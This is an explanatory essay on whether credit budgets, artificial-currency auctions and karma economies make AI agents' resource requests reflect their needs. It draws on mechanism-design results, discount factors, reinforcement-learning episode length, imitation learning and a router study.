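# Whether budgets and allowances work as incentives for learned AI agents

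## How a limited allowance is supposed to make requests honest

Many organisations share out a scarce resource without selling it, as when several university laboratories use one computer cluster or a charity divides donated food among food banks. Each participant knows how badly it needs the resource today, but the allocator, who decides who gets it, does not. A common solution is to give each participant an allowance, which is a limited stock of requests, credits or tokens for a stated period. Whatever a participant spends now, it cannot spend later. Economists and computer scientists have mostly studied such schemes for people and institutions. More recently, researchers have proposed them for AI agents, which are programs built on language models that carry out tasks for a user and compete for computing time, data and tools. An allowance works by giving its holder a reason to hold back,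 and a program whose behaviour comes from training may or may not respond to that reason.

### Why free requests say so little

Suppose two agents want the cluster tonight. One has a deadline and values the slot at 10. The other would find the slot mildly convenient and values it at 1. These numbers are the agents' private needs, meaning how much each currently values the resource, and the allocator cannot observe them. If requests don't use up any allowance, the second agent loses nothing by also reporting 10, and it goes without the slot if it honestly reports 1. *Near-Optimal Mechanisms for Resource Allocation Without Monetary Transfers* (Blanchard and Jaillet, 2024) concludes that such reports "carry virtually no information". At most, they show whether an agent wants the resource at all.

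Charging money would distinguish the two agents, because money has other uses and the agent with the mild need would rather keep it. But a university may not want to sell cluster time to its own laboratories, and a food charity can hardly auction food. Without money, it is nearly impossible to make requests honest when there is only a single decision. A mechanism is strategy-proof if no agent can gain by misreporting, whatever the others do. Blanchard and Jaillet recall a classical theorem showing that, with three or more possible outcomes, in general only a dictatorship is strategy-proof.

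If the same agents return each round, the allocator can encourage honesty by making each request reduce what the agent can claim later. *Robust Resource Allocation via Competitive Subsidies* (2025) traces this idea to Jackson and Sonnenschein's 2007 work on linking decisions, in which a claim made on one occasion affects what the same agent can claim on others.

### The auction in artificial currency

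The most studied version is a repeated first-price auction in artificial currency, that is, in credits that buy only the shared resource and have no value outside the scheme. Lin, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Online Resource Sharing*, describe it with the laboratories and their cluster:

1. Each agent has a fair share, a fraction of the resource to which it has a claim. For a period of T rounds the allocator credits it with its share times T. Five equal laboratories over 100 rounds start with 20 credits each.
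2. In every round each agent learns its own need for that round and submits a bid no larger than its balance.
3. The highest bidder gets the resource and pays its own bid. The others pay nothing.
4. The winner's balance falls by the amount of its bid, and everyone else's carries over unchanged.

Nobody receives the credits an agent spends. In *Robust Pseudo-Markets for Reusable Public Resources* (2023), as in most of this literature, an agent's utility comes only from the allocations it wins, not from holding credits. Csóka (2026), in *A 1.283 Price-of-Anarchy Bound for the Repeated Virtual First-Price Auction*, adds that credits left at the end are worth nothing, so the only drawback of winning is "reduced future purchasing power". A laboratory that exaggerates its need on a quiet day will probably win, but it will have less to bid with when the deadline comes.

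The possible gain over a fixed rota is large. Suppose each of the five laboratories has a need of 10 in a fifth of all rounds and a need of 1 in the rest. Its average need is 2.8, so a rota that gives it a fifth of the rounds regardless of need yields an average of 0.56 per round. Lin and colleagues prove that an agent that bids only in its high-need rounds, drawing the size of each bid at random from a fixed range, secures about 59% of its "ideal utility" over many rounds, however the other agents behave. Ideal utility is the most an agent could get from its fair share of the rounds if it could choose them freely. Here that is 2 per round, so the agent is guaranteed about 1.17, roughly twice what the rota yields. In the long run, Csóka's newer bidding strategy secures a fifth of the average highest need among five such agents, or about 1.41 per round.

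Those figures apply to an agent that follows the strategy. Csóka's strategy depends on the agent's current need, its share of the remaining credits and the number of rounds left, so the guarantee does not cover an agent that ignores the last two. The main efficiency result (no feasible allocation could improve every agent's outcome by more than a factor of 1.283) likewise applies to equilibria, where each agent already does about as well as it can against the others. Lin and colleagues' strategy is less demanding. An agent could follow it by obeying an instruction to bid only when its need is high, without considering the future, so a record of restrained bidding does not by itself prove that the budget caused the restraint.

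### Promises of later service

The allocator can also promise future service directly instead of using credits. In this promised-utility version, it tracks how much service it owes each agent. An agent that reports a high need gets more now but is promised less for later, and one that reports a low need gets the reverse.

Write P(v) for the chance of service now after a report of v, W(v) for the average worth per round of the service promised from the next round on, and δ for the discount factor, a number from 0 to 1 for the weight the agent gives to a benefit one round later. In Blanchard and Jaillet's account an agent with true need u picks the report v that maximises

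(1 − δ) · u · P(v) + δ · W(v).

The allocator has to choose P and W so that the truth, v = u, is the best report. Expected service now and the promise for later must also add up to what the allocator owed before.

Only the second term gives the agent a reason to report honestly. Suppose that the laboratory with needs of 10 and 1 is always served when it reports 10 and never when it reports 1. The largest reward the allocator can offer for reporting 1 is service in every later round instead of none, a difference of 2.8 per round. An agent with a need of 1 will therefore report honestly only if 2.8δ is at least 1 − δ, which requires a discount factor of about 0.26 or more. If the agent is less patient, the allocator can keep reports honest only by making service depend less on them. Blanchard and Jaillet note that at a discount factor of 0, the allocator can achieve exactly what it could without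 reports, provided that needs are never zero.

Promises can be more efficient than credits. Blanchard and Jaillet cite a result for two agents with smoothly varying needs: as δ approaches 1, the welfare lost to strategic behaviour can shrink in proportion to 1 − δ under promises, but no faster than the square root of 1 − δ under credits. However, *To Spend or to Gain* (Berriaud, Elokda and colleagues, 2024) points out that the allocator must know how every agent's needs vary before it can compute the right promise. With credits, the agents do that work instead.

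### The shadow price

In each round, an agent with a balance has to decide whether winning is worth the credits it would take, which depends on what those credits would buy later. The shadow price is the value to the agent of one more credit, and so what it gives up by spending one. *Online Resource Allocation under Horizon Uncertainty* (2022) treats it as a price on the resource that accounts for the opportunity cost of using it up. An agent that plans should therefore request a slot only if its need exceeds the slot's price in credits times the shadow price. If a credit is worth 2 units of need and a slot costs 3 credits, the agent should request the slot only when its need is above 6.

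Berriaud and colleagues derive this rule for commuters who bid credits for a fast lane. The winners pay the highest losing bid, and the allocator divides the payments equally among everyone. A commuter who knew all future prices would win on exactly the days when the value of the time saved exceeds the shadow price times the price in credits, and could do so by bidding that value divided by the shadow price. In a first-price auction the agent must also guess how low a winning bid can go, but the same rounds are worth winning. Real commuters do not know future prices, so they have to learn the shadow price. Berriaud and colleagues' procedure raises the estimate after a round in which the agent spends more than it receives, and lowers it after a round in which it spends less. This is a form of pacing, or spreading spending so that a budget lasts for the whole period.

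The bid depends heavily on the estimated shadow price. In an auction for money, the usual pacing rule divides the value by 1 plus the shadow price, because money is worth something outside the auction. Artificial currency isn't, so the 1 drops out and the bid grows without limit as the estimate approaches zero. An agent that puts a low value on future rounds therefore has no reason to hold back credits comparable to its reason for holding back money. Berriaud and colleagues had to impose a minimum on the estimate to stop an agent from draining its balance while it was still learning.

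### Three meanings of "binding"

People who design budgets often ask whether a budget "binds", and the word covers three different facts.

Saying that a budget works may mean that a hard cap stops the agent. Once the balance reaches zero, the system refuses the next request, whether or not the agent takes the limit into account.

In optimisation, a budget binds when one more unit of it would let the agent achieve more. *DARTS* (2026), a study of experiments with limited budgets, gives the standard reading that the shadow price, the value of one more unit, is positive when the budget binds and zero when there is slack. *ERRAND* (2026) applies this to an AI agent's budget for maintaining its memory. When the budget does not bind at the optimum, any rule that covers every worthwhile item does equally well, and setting priorities among them adds nothing.

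Or it may mean that the budget has an incentive effect: the agent chooses differently even before a cap stops it, because spending now leaves less for later. Honest requests depend on this effect. A cap limits an agent's total but gives it no reason to save its requests for rounds when its need is high. Scarcity does give it a reason in principle, if the agent takes later rounds into account.

### One token, two rounds

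A small example shows how the three differ. An agent has one token for two rounds, and using a token always secures the resource. In each round, the agent's need is 10 with probability 0.2 and 1 with probability 0.8, independently of the other round.

The second round is the last, so an agent that still has its token spends it whatever its need, since meeting even a need of 1 is better than nothing. A token saved for that round is therefore worth 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.8 on average, or 2.8δ as valued in the first round.

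In the first round, an agent with a need of 10 spends at once, because 10 exceeds the value of saving, 2.8δ, for every possible δ. An agent with a need of 1 saves only if δ exceeds 1/2.8, or about 0.36. Above that threshold, a first-round request always means a need of 10. Below it, the agent makes a request whether its need is 1 or 10, so the allocator learns nothing. Even a perfectly patient agent has no reason to save in the last round, so an allowance screens requests only in earlier rounds.

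With δ = 1, the agent that saves gets an average total of 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2.8 = 4.24 over the two rounds, while one that always spends at once gets 2.8. The saver's token goes to a need of 10 in 36% of periods, compared with 20% for the other agent. An agent that always spends at once does no better than it would under a rota that gave it the first round of every pair.

If the agent has two tokens instead, it can request the resource in both rounds, so a token saved from the first round has no use in the second. The shadow price is therefore zero, and a sensible agent requests the resource even when its need is 1. In all the cases below, the agent's first-round need is 1.

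| Tokens and agent | Is the budget scarce? | First-round choice | Does the cap stop it in round two? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token; round two counts fully (δ = 1) | Yes | Saves | No |
| One token; round two does not count (δ = 0) | Yes, for the user it serves | Spends | Yes |
| Two tokens; round two counts fully | No | Spends | No |
| Two tokens; agent saves anyway | No | Saves | No |

The last row is hoarding, which means leaving a balance unspent even when spending it would serve the agent's goal. Hoarding changes behaviour but does not help honest allocation. The two agents with one token both finish the period with one token spent and none left, so the totals are not enough to tell which of them responded to the budget. Finding an incentive effect requires looking at when the agent spent and what its need was at that moment.

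The threshold of 0.36 rises if other agents compete for the second round. If a saved token then wins only half the time, saving is worth 1.4δ and the threshold doubles to about 0.71. If it wins less than 36% of the time, no discount factor up to 1 is high enough to make saving worthwhile. Adding rounds does not lower the threshold. An agent that will not wait one round for 2.8 will not wait at any earlier round either, because it knows it will spend the token at the next opportunity.

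### What the agent has to do

The calculation is trivial for a planner, and the required patience, 0.36, is low. Even so, the token could affect the agent's first choice only if the agent met four conditions.

- It sees its balance, and knows how long the balance has to last. An agent that cannot tell one token from two cannot tell whether saving is worth 2.8δ or nothing.
- It links spending to later loss. A number on a screen is not yet a constraint; the agent has to expect that a request now will mean a refusal later.
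- It values the later entitlement, meaning what the unspent balance will let it obtain. This is the discount factor in the example. An agent may predict the refusal correctly and still give it no weight.
- It plans accordingly. It needs some estimate of its future needs and of the competition, it has to compare that with the need in front of it, and it has to act on the result.

The theory usually takes all four for granted. That is reasonable for a laboratory or a food bank, which will still exist next month and will be affected by a shortage. *Dynamic Auction Mechanisms in a Closed-Credit Economy* (2026), on the exchange of air traffic slots, describes a currency "whose value derives from future allocation opportunities", which plainly matter to an airline. Berriaud and colleagues are more cautious about the planning step, since users have to learn what the currency is worth and how to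 spend it at the same time. They also observe that an analysis of equilibria means little unless agents actually reach one. But their model still assumes that commuters care about later rounds, because they want to minimise delay over the whole horizon.

Proposals for AI agents inherit these assumptions. In the most prominent, *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto suggest giving every user the same initial amount of a virtual currency. Each user's agent would bid this currency for computing power, proprietary data, specialised tools or high-priority slots for running tasks. They take the design from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who used an imaginary auction among people with equal purchasing power to define a fair division of resources. Equal endowments would stop users with better agents from outspending the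 rest, and bids would ideally reflect how strongly each user wants each thing. The allocator might also issue more currency from time to time.

Tomašev and colleagues say that this depends on the agents. To make reasonable bids, agents would need "deep understanding" and precise instructions, and higher bids might require extra approval. They also warn that more capable agents may bid more skilfully and so bring back the inequality that equal endowments were meant to remove. These conditions mostly concern competence, such as seeing the balance and planning. An agent could meet them and still not care about next week's credits. If the currency can be exchanged for ordinary money, which Tomašev and colleagues consider possible, it has some value outside the scheme, but the agent still has to care about that value. They consider an allocation fair if no user would prefer another user's resources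 and unspent currency to their own. Unspent currency belongs in that comparison only if it will buy something later, and it will do the user little good if their agent ignores future needs when it bids.

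## What happens to the allocation when agents do not plan ahead

An agent that ignores its later needs spends its credits too early, so its user gets too little in later rounds. Other users may also be worse off, depending on how many agents behave this way and where the spent credits go. The clearest results come from the karma economy, a scheme in which the credits one agent spends go to other agents, so none leave the system.

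### The karma economy

*A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources* (Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues, 2022) describes a large population in which randomly chosen pairs of agents compete for a single resource. They might be two passengers who want the same ride-hailing driver, or two self-driving cars that reach a crossing together. As in the artificial-currency auction, the two bid from their balances of credits, called karma, and the higher bid wins. Bids are whole numbers, and a coin toss settles ties. Only the loser bears a cost, which equals its private need at that moment.

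Elokda and colleagues compare two payment rules. Under "pay bid to peer", the winner pays its bid to the rival it beat. Under "pay bid to society", the bid goes into a common pool that is shared among all agents. Both rules keep the total amount of currency constant, so the economy can run indefinitely without new allowances. *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (2025) extends the pool version to several resources at once, with each winner paying the lowest winning bid.

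In the main case, an agent's need is usually 1 and rarely 10. The agent often gets some warning by first passing through a state where its need is still 1 but likely to rise to 10. Elokda and colleagues compare this to knowing that tomorrow you must reach the airport in the rush hour. The average balance is 10 credits. They compute a stationary Nash equilibrium, which is a bidding rule and a distribution of balances such that no agent can gain by bidding differently and the distribution stays the same from round to round. They prove that such an equilibrium exists for discount factors below 1, but leave open whether it is unique and whether learning agents would reach it.

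At a discount factor of 0.98, with payments going into the pool, agents bid sparingly in equilibrium. They bid more when their need is 10 than when it is 1. An agent that is short of credits bids zero in the warning state to save for the need it expects. As a result, agents tend to have larger balances when their need is high.

Elokda and colleagues simulated 200 agents with 1,000 interactions each, all following the equilibrium for a given discount factor, and ran every simulation 10 times. They compared the outcomes with those of a coin toss, strict turn-taking and an all-knowing dictator who always serves the greater need. If needs of 10 come up a tenth of the time, the average cost per contest is 0.95 with a coin toss and about 0.55 with the dictator. With patient agents, both payment rules came close to the dictator's efficiency, although the system never observed anyone's need. They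 also spread access far more evenly than the dictator did.

The scheme gives no extra service to agents that are often in great need. In one test, a tenth of the agents had a need of 10 half the time, while the rest had a need of 10 only a tenth of the time. The agents with frequent high needs won about 44% of their contests, whereas the dictator would have given them 68%. The balance makes an agent choose among its own needs but does little to compare them with other agents' needs.

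### When the future counts for nothing

An agent with a discount factor of 0 gets no benefit from the credits it keeps, and a higher bid can only improve its chance of winning now. Bidding the whole balance is therefore a dominant strategy: no other bid does better, whatever the other agents bid. When agents bid this way, their bids reveal their balances but not their needs, and the payment rule determines what a balance reflects.

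Suppose first that the winner pays the rival:

1. Two agents with 10 and 8 credits meet, and both bid everything. The agent with 10 wins.
2. It pays its 10 credits to the loser, so the winner now has 0 and the loser 18.
3. Whenever two agents with credits meet, the loser ends up with all the credits of both, and the number of agents with any credits falls by one.
4. When an agent with credits meets an agent with none, it wins and hands over everything. The credits change hands, but the number of holders stays the same.
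5. The holders become fewer until a single agent has every credit in the system. With 200 agents and an average of 10, that agent has 2,000 credits and the other 199 have none.

From then on, both agents bid zero in almost every contest, and a coin toss breaks the tie. In Elokda and colleagues' results, when the discount factor is 0, this rule is exactly as fair and efficient as allocating by coin toss.

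If the payment goes into the common pool instead, the winner still loses its whole balance, but the loser keeps its own and everyone receives a share of the pool. An agent's balance therefore grows with each loss and drops to a single share after a win, so the agent that has gone longer without winning usually has the larger balance. If every agent competes once per round and the shares are equal, an agent's long-run chance of winning is 25% after a win, about 69% after one loss and about 93% after two losses in a row, compared with 50% each time under a coin toss.

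The agents thus roughly take turns without intending to. But a balance depends only on past wins, so an agent with a need of 10 is no more likely to win than one with a need of 1. An operator who looked only at how evenly the agents share the resource could think the scheme was working, even though the bids no longer reflected need.

Moderate impatience does less damage. At a discount factor of 0.7, paying the rival leaves many agents almost out of credits when their need is 10, so they can't outbid rivals whose need is 1. With the pool, most still have enough. The pool did better across the discount factors that Elokda and colleagues tested. At 0.95 or 0.99, agents avoid low balances on their own, and the choice of rule matters little.

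Elokda and colleagues consider high discount factors natural in many cases, because users expect to stay in the system for a long time. But a program can stay in a system for years and still choose each bid as if the current round were the last.

### What the older proofs assume about patience

Theorems on allocation without money often promise nearly ideal results, and they build in patience in different ways.

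In *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, Jackson and Sonnenschein (2004) consider many independent copies of the same decision and require each agent's reports to match the known frequencies of its needs. For example, a laboratory with a need of 10 in a fifth of all rounds would have to report 10 in exactly 20 of 100 rounds. Its best strategy is then to report 10 when its need really is 10, as far as the quota allows. They prove that, as the number of copies grows, an agent that is as truthful as the quota permits gets close to its target utility.

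Linking even two decisions helps. In one voting example, two agents want opposite outcomes and one of them cares more. The agent who cares more loses half the time when the votes are separate, and linking two votes reduces this to a quarter.

Agents do not need to be patient in this model because each one submits all its reports at once, and the benefits from all the decisions are added together. If the decisions arrive one at a time, the quota becomes an allowance, and a laboratory with a discount factor of 0 would use up its 20 high reports in the first 20 rounds.

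*Dynamic Allocation without Money* (Guo and Hörner, 2020) models a single agent whose needs arrive one at a time. A principal can supply the agent with one unit per round, at a cost, and wants to do so only when the agent's need is high. The best scheme is a "quantified entitlement", a number of units that the agent may claim in a row, whatever its need. If the agent passes up the current round's unit, the principal adds just enough later units to the entitlement to make an agent with a low need indifferent between taking the unit and waiting.

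Their two-round example shows how sensitive the scheme is to the agent's patience. A unit is worth 3 to the agent when its need is high and 1 when its need is low, and neither the principal nor the agent discounts the future. If tomorrow's need is equally likely to be high or low, a unit tomorrow is worth 2 on average. The principal therefore promises an agent that passes today a 50% chance of a unit tomorrow. This promise is worth 1, the same as a unit today is worth to an agent with a low need. If the agent instead has a discount factor δ below 1, the promise is worth only δ, so the agent takes the unit today. The principal could promise a higher chance, but below a discount factor of 0.5 even a certain unit tomorrow would not be enough. If a low need has a 75% chance of continuing, a unit tomorrow is worth only 1.5 on average to an agent with a low need today, and the minimum discount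 factor rises to about 0.67.

Guo and Hörner call persistence, rather than impatience, the challenge in their model. That makes sense when the principal knows the discount factor and can design the entitlement around it. Even then, the efficient phase eventually ends in one of two ways: the entitlement falls to zero and the agent never receives another unit, or it grows without limit and the agent receives every unit from then on.

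Blanchard and Jaillet also prove that, for any number of agents and any needs within fixed bounds, the loss compared with an ideal allocation is at most of the order of the square root of 1 − δ. The loss can shrink exponentially fast if agents often tie for the highest need, as laboratories with needs of only 10 and 1 would. The allocator can then reward or punish an agent through how it breaks ties, without reducing overall welfare.

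These results are informative when the discount factor δ is close to 1. The square root of 1 − δ is 0.14 at δ = 0.98, 0.55 at δ = 0.7 and 1 at δ = 0, where the bound gives no useful guarantee. A fixed end date also limits the gains. Over T rounds, the loss cannot shrink faster than 1/T, however often agents tie, because no later rounds remain to back up promises made near the end.

### When only some agents plan

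A real system would probably contain both kinds of agent. The example of one token and two rounds shows how few non-planners it takes to spoil the signal. Suppose that a share q of agents always requests the resource in the first round, and that the rest save their token unless their need is 10. All the agents with a need of 10 make a request, and they are 20% of the population. Of the 80% with a need of 1, only the share q does. The chance that a first-round request reflects a need of 10 is therefore

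0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8q).

In that example, a token always secured the resource. If two agents instead compete for a single slot, and a coin toss picks the winner when both request it, an agent with a need of 10 loses the slot to a rival with a need of 1 with probability 0.8 × q × 0.5, or 0.4q.

| Share that always requests (q) | Agents requesting in round one | Chance that a request reflects a need of 10 | Chance that a need of 10 loses to a need of 1 |
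|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 28% | 0.71 | 4% |
| 0.25 | 40% | 0.50 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 0.33 | 20% |
| 1 | 100% | 0.20 | 40% |

The reliability of a request falls fastest as the first few non-planners are added, because low needs are four times as common as high ones. If one agent in ten is a non-planner, more than a quarter of all requests are misleading. Given the frequency of high needs, an allocator can estimate q, the share of non-planners, from the total number of requests, but it cannot identify which requests come from agents with a need of 10. The harm to other users grows more slowly, in direct proportion to q, so a scheme with a few non-planners may still be well worth having.

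Agents may also differ in how well they plan. Elokda and colleagues study a population in which half the agents have a discount factor of 0.7 and half have 0.99, which they interpret as a difference in strategic competence. When payments go into the pool, the patient half bids slightly less and builds up much larger balances. It wins more often and has higher average rewards, though the gap is fairly small. This is a mild form of the inequality that Tomašev and colleagues expected if some users' agents bid more skilfully than others. A tax on balances evens out the difference in Elokda and colleagues' model. The tax is 0.005 times the square of the balance, so an agent with 10 credits pays half a credit and an agent with 20 pays 2 credits. The proceeds are shared equally.

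### Too much saving

Hoarding has the opposite effect on requests. Suppose some agents never spend their token in the first round, even when their need is 10. Every first-round request still reflects a high need if the other agents plan, but some high needs go unserved. An agent that always waits for the second round does no better on average than one that always spends at once, and an agent that never spends gets nothing.

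Hoarding also makes other agents' overspending more harmful. If a tenth of the agents always request and nobody hoards, 71% of first-round requests reflect a need of 10. If half the agents hoard in the first round and a tenth still always request, the figure drops to 56%, because the hoarders withhold honest requests while the misleading ones continue.

In the karma economy, agents can save too much even when each is doing the best it can for itself. Elokda and colleagues computed an equilibrium for agents that do not discount the future. These agents bid one credit when their need is 10 and nothing otherwise, however large their balance. This resembles an honest declaration of need, and the allocation remains efficient, but access is much less even than with slightly less patient agents. Many agents have no credit left when their need is 10. Those with large balances still bid only one credit,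 so an agent that has often given way gains no advantage over one that has not, and the turn-taking breaks down. Elokda and colleagues call this hoarding and suggest letting credits expire, for example through the tax on balances.

In this model, the group does best when agents care a great deal about later rounds but still discount them a little, so more patience is not always better.

### How people manage

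People do not follow the equilibrium either. In *Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma*, Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues (2024) tested the pool version online with 400 participants recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. After five practice rounds, they played 50 rounds in groups of 20. Each participant began with 9 credits and could hold at most 18. In every round, participants saw their need and balance, had 10 seconds to bid against an anonymous opponent, and then learned the result.

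The experiment varied participants' needs and the bids they could make. In half of the groups, needs were 1 or 5 with equal probability. In the other half, they were 9 a quarter of the time and 1 otherwise. Within each half, some groups could bid any amount up to their balance, while others could bid only zero or half of it. A participant's score rose by their need in each round they won, and their bonus depended on the final score.

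Nineteen of the 20 groups did better than random allocation. The median group gained about 5% where high needs were frequent and about 9% where they were rarer and more intense. If the participant with the greater need had won every contest, the average gains would have been about 33% and 50%. The median group therefore captured less than a fifth of the possible gain, whereas the equilibrium comes within 1% of full efficiency. But the gains were widespread. When the researchers ranked participants by gain and compared each tenth with the corresponding tenth under random allocation, only the lowest tenth did worse, and it included most of the 23 people who had dropped out.

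Participants departed from equilibrium mainly by bidding too much when their need was low (1). The median bid was 3 credits at low need and 4 at high need, though a software error lost the record of some losing bids, which may have raised these figures slightly. Elokda and colleagues compared average bids with the equilibria for several discount factors. Bids at high need resembled those of agents with a factor between 0.8 and 0.98, while bids at low need were closer to those of agents with a factor of 0.6. The best-performing tenth of participants bid like far-sighted agents at both levels, and the worst-performing tenth bid about the same whatever their need.

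The 0.6 probably arose because many participants did not work out what a saved credit would be worth, or did not manage to within 10 seconds. It is not a good measure of how much they cared about the future, because a point in round 50 counted as much towards the bonus as a point in round 1, and the whole session lasted at most 40 minutes. The instructions also told participants to think about when to save.

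A smaller test supports this explanation. Elokda and colleagues had 28 graduate students from a course in applied game theory play one version of the game, in which high needs were frequent and players chose their bids freely. The students' median individual gain over random allocation was about 37%, close to the equilibrium level, compared with 13% for the online participants in the same version. The students may also have been more motivated, so training may not explain the whole difference. The online participants also didn't have to match the equilibrium exactly to benefit. Those whose bids were off by about one credit on average did almost as well as the equilibrium predicts, and those who were off by three still gained in most versions of the game.

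## Whether training gives an agent a reason to save

Participants in Elokda and colleagues' karma experiment knew that later rounds would count towards their bonus, but a trained agent starts with no such stake. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a number called a reward for the results, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever led to high rewards. It ends up with a policy, a rule that maps what it observes to what it does. Whether that policy treats a falling balance as something to avoid depends largely on which rewards the training procedure adds together.

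### What the return includes

Training proceeds in episodes, such as single conversations or coding tasks. The return is the sum of the rewards from a given step to the end of the episode. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a Google DeepMind study of deliberately short-sighted training, write out the standard objective. At step t of an episode that ends at step T, the policy should choose the action with the highest expected value of

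r(t) + δ · r(t+1) + δ² · r(t+2) + … + δ^(T−t) · r(T),

where r is the reward at each step and δ is the discount factor, which the developer sets.

The balance does not appear in this sum, so an unspent credit counts only through the rewards it helps the agent earn by step T. Training therefore reinforces saving only if the benefit comes within the same episode.

Suppose the earlier agent, with one token for two rounds, is rewarded with the need it meets. If an episode covers both rounds and the agent has a need of 1, spending is worth 1 and saving is worth 2.8δ, as they were for the planner, so training favours saving if δ is above about 0.36. If an episode covers only one round, spending earns 1 and saving earns 0, because the round in which the token would have been useful belongs to another episode. The policy then learns to spend whatever the value of δ.

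Even when the episode covers both rounds, a learner gets little evidence that saving helps. A saved token meets a need worth 10 only one time in five. Otherwise it earns 1, the same as it would have earned in the first round. A learner that tries saving ten times has about an 11% chance of never seeing it help. Over a longer budget period, the benefit also comes longer after the choice that produced it and is mixed with the results of many other choices.

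### Episodes and budget periods

Suppose a laboratory's agent gets 20 tokens every 100 rounds, with the same needs of 10 and 1, and an episode lasts 500 rounds. Because each budget period fits within the episode, the benefits of saving count towards the return. The policy can learn to keep tokens for needs of 10. If its input includes the number of rounds left in the period, it can also learn to use up spare tokens just before the allowance renews. The episode should end when a budget period ends, because if it stops halfway through one, the policy learns to empty its balance by then.

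Now suppose an episode lasts only 10 rounds, which is shorter than the budget period. If every training episode starts with the full 20 tokens, the agent never runs short and learns to make a request in every round. Over a real budget period, it would use up its tokens in the first 20 rounds and meet needs worth about 56. A simple rule of requesting only when the need is 10 would meet needs worth about 184.

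The developer could instead carry the balance over from one training episode to the next. Some episodes would then start with, for example, three tokens, and the policy would learn to ration them over the episode's 10 rounds rather than over the rest of the budget period. In the tenth round it would spend a token on any need, because a leftover token adds nothing to the return. Such an agent would respond to its balance but still overspend. A tester who saw it hold back at low balances might conclude that the allowance was working, unless they also checked whether the restraint disappeared towards the end of each task.

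If the agent's input doesn't include its balance, the agent can learn only an average level of restraint, even when episodes are long enough. Suppose it has one token in a share p of the two-round episodes and two tokens in the rest, and cannot tell which. When its first-round need is 1 and δ = 1, saving gains 1.8 on average with one token and loses 1 with two. Its best policy is therefore to always save if p is above about 36%, and otherwise never to save. An agent that always saves looks thrifty, but it also saves when it has two tokens and would do better to spend one. An agent could partly reconstruct its balance if it remembered its own requests and knew how many tokens it started with.

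### Lengthening the return

The direct remedy is to make an episode as long as the budget period, but this takes a lot of computation if the allowance has to last for a month of tasks. Another option is to link several episodes. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) presents LaMer, which trains a language-model agent over a series of attempts at a task and applies a second discount factor to rewards from later attempts, so that the agent can explore early and use what it learns afterwards. The same method could reinforce saving if the balance carried over between attempts. In the token example with one round per episode, saving would earn more discounted reward than spending once the second factor exceeded about 0.36.

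What the agent learns depends heavily on how training counts the rewards from linked episodes. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) describes two objectives, one that adds up the rewards of all the episodes and one that counts only the last. *MAGE* (2026), which trains language-model agents to adapt to opponents, also uses the final episode's reward. Counting only the last episode suits exploration, because the agent can try things in earlier episodes without losing reward. With a budget, it would teach the agent to hoard. The agent would keep its token even if its first-round need were 10, because reward earned in that round wouldn't count.

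A developer could also keep the episodes short and reward the agent for each token it has left at the end. In a one-round episode, a reward of 2.8 per unspent token reproduces the planner's choices exactly. With a reward below 1 the agent always spends, and with a reward above 10 it never does. But the developer has to work out the right value, which is the shadow price that the agent was supposed to estimate for itself.

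### Copying restraint

Developers also train agents by imitation, in which the agent learns to predict what a demonstrator would do. This training does not use a return. If the demonstrator's choices depend on a balance that the agent can see, the agent can learn to respond to the balance in the same way, but the demonstrations may not show what the demonstrator's choices depend on.

Suppose the demonstrator always starts with one token for two rounds and plans perfectly. In the first round it makes a request only if its need is 10. A learner can predict all of these first-round choices from the need alone, because the starting balance never varies. A learner that does so will still save when its need is 1, even if it has two tokens or the operator announces that unspent tokens now expire after the first round. A planner would spend in both cases. The learner has learned when the demonstrator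 saves but not why, so its first-round choices differ from a planner's only when the terms change.

### A router that learned to save

Xu, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *SeqRoute*, trained the same small neural network by reinforcement learning and by imitation. The network is a router whose only task is to choose which of two language models answers each message in a chat session. One model has 8 billion parameters, and the other has 70 billion and produces text that costs ten times as much. Each session has up to four turns and a single budget, so one training episode covers one budget period. At each turn, the router receives the fraction of the budget that remains and a numerical summary of the conversation. It earns a quality score between 0 and 1 for each answer and loses 5 points if the budget runs out, which also ends the session.

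The router was trained offline, so it learned from recorded sessions and did not try out choices on live users. The recorded sessions had no budgets, so Xu and colleagues replayed each one under five hypothetical budgets and marked where each budget would have run out.

| Router | Rise in use of the large model as the balance goes from empty to full | Sessions that ran out of budget |
|---|---|---|
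| Reinforcement learning | 13 points | 24.3% |
| Imitation, same inputs | 2 points | 31.8% |
| Reinforcement learning, no balance shown | −1 point | 34.1% |

The first column restates fitted slopes as percentage points. After five decisions, the router trained by reinforcement learning had 41.6% of its budget left, compared with 34.5% for the router trained by imitation. (Xu and colleagues do not explain how a session of at most four turns contains five decisions.) When the router was not given its balance, it chose the large model 58.5% of the time, compared with 39.3% when it was. When Xu and colleagues supplied the balance as a logarithm, the router chose the large model 94.2% of the time and ran out of budget in 65% of sessions.

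This is good evidence that training on a return covering the whole budget period can make a policy sensitive to its balance. It is weaker evidence about imitation, because the imitation-trained router reproduced the behaviour in its recorded sessions, and those sessions contained no budget-respecting behaviour to copy. They had no budgets and used the two models equally often.

The penalty for running out also complicates the result. It was 5 points, more than the router could earn from four perfect answers, so the router had a strong reason to avoid an empty balance apart from the answers it would miss. An ordinary allowance has no such penalty. Xu and colleagues instead emphasise their training method, which lowers the estimated value of choices that are rare in the data, and they suggest that expensive choices at low balances were rare. If so, the imitation-trained router should also have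 avoided them, but it hardly did.

The router also did not save especially well. Always using the small model gave a better return on Xu and colleagues' own measure (−2.94 against the router's −3.44), as did a hand-written rule that compared the remaining budget per turn with the large model's cost. Both alternatives ran out of budget in only 0.1% of sessions. Xu and colleagues could lower the router's rate to 0.3% by subtracting a charge for cost from its estimates, a shadow price set from outside, but the router then almost never used the large model.

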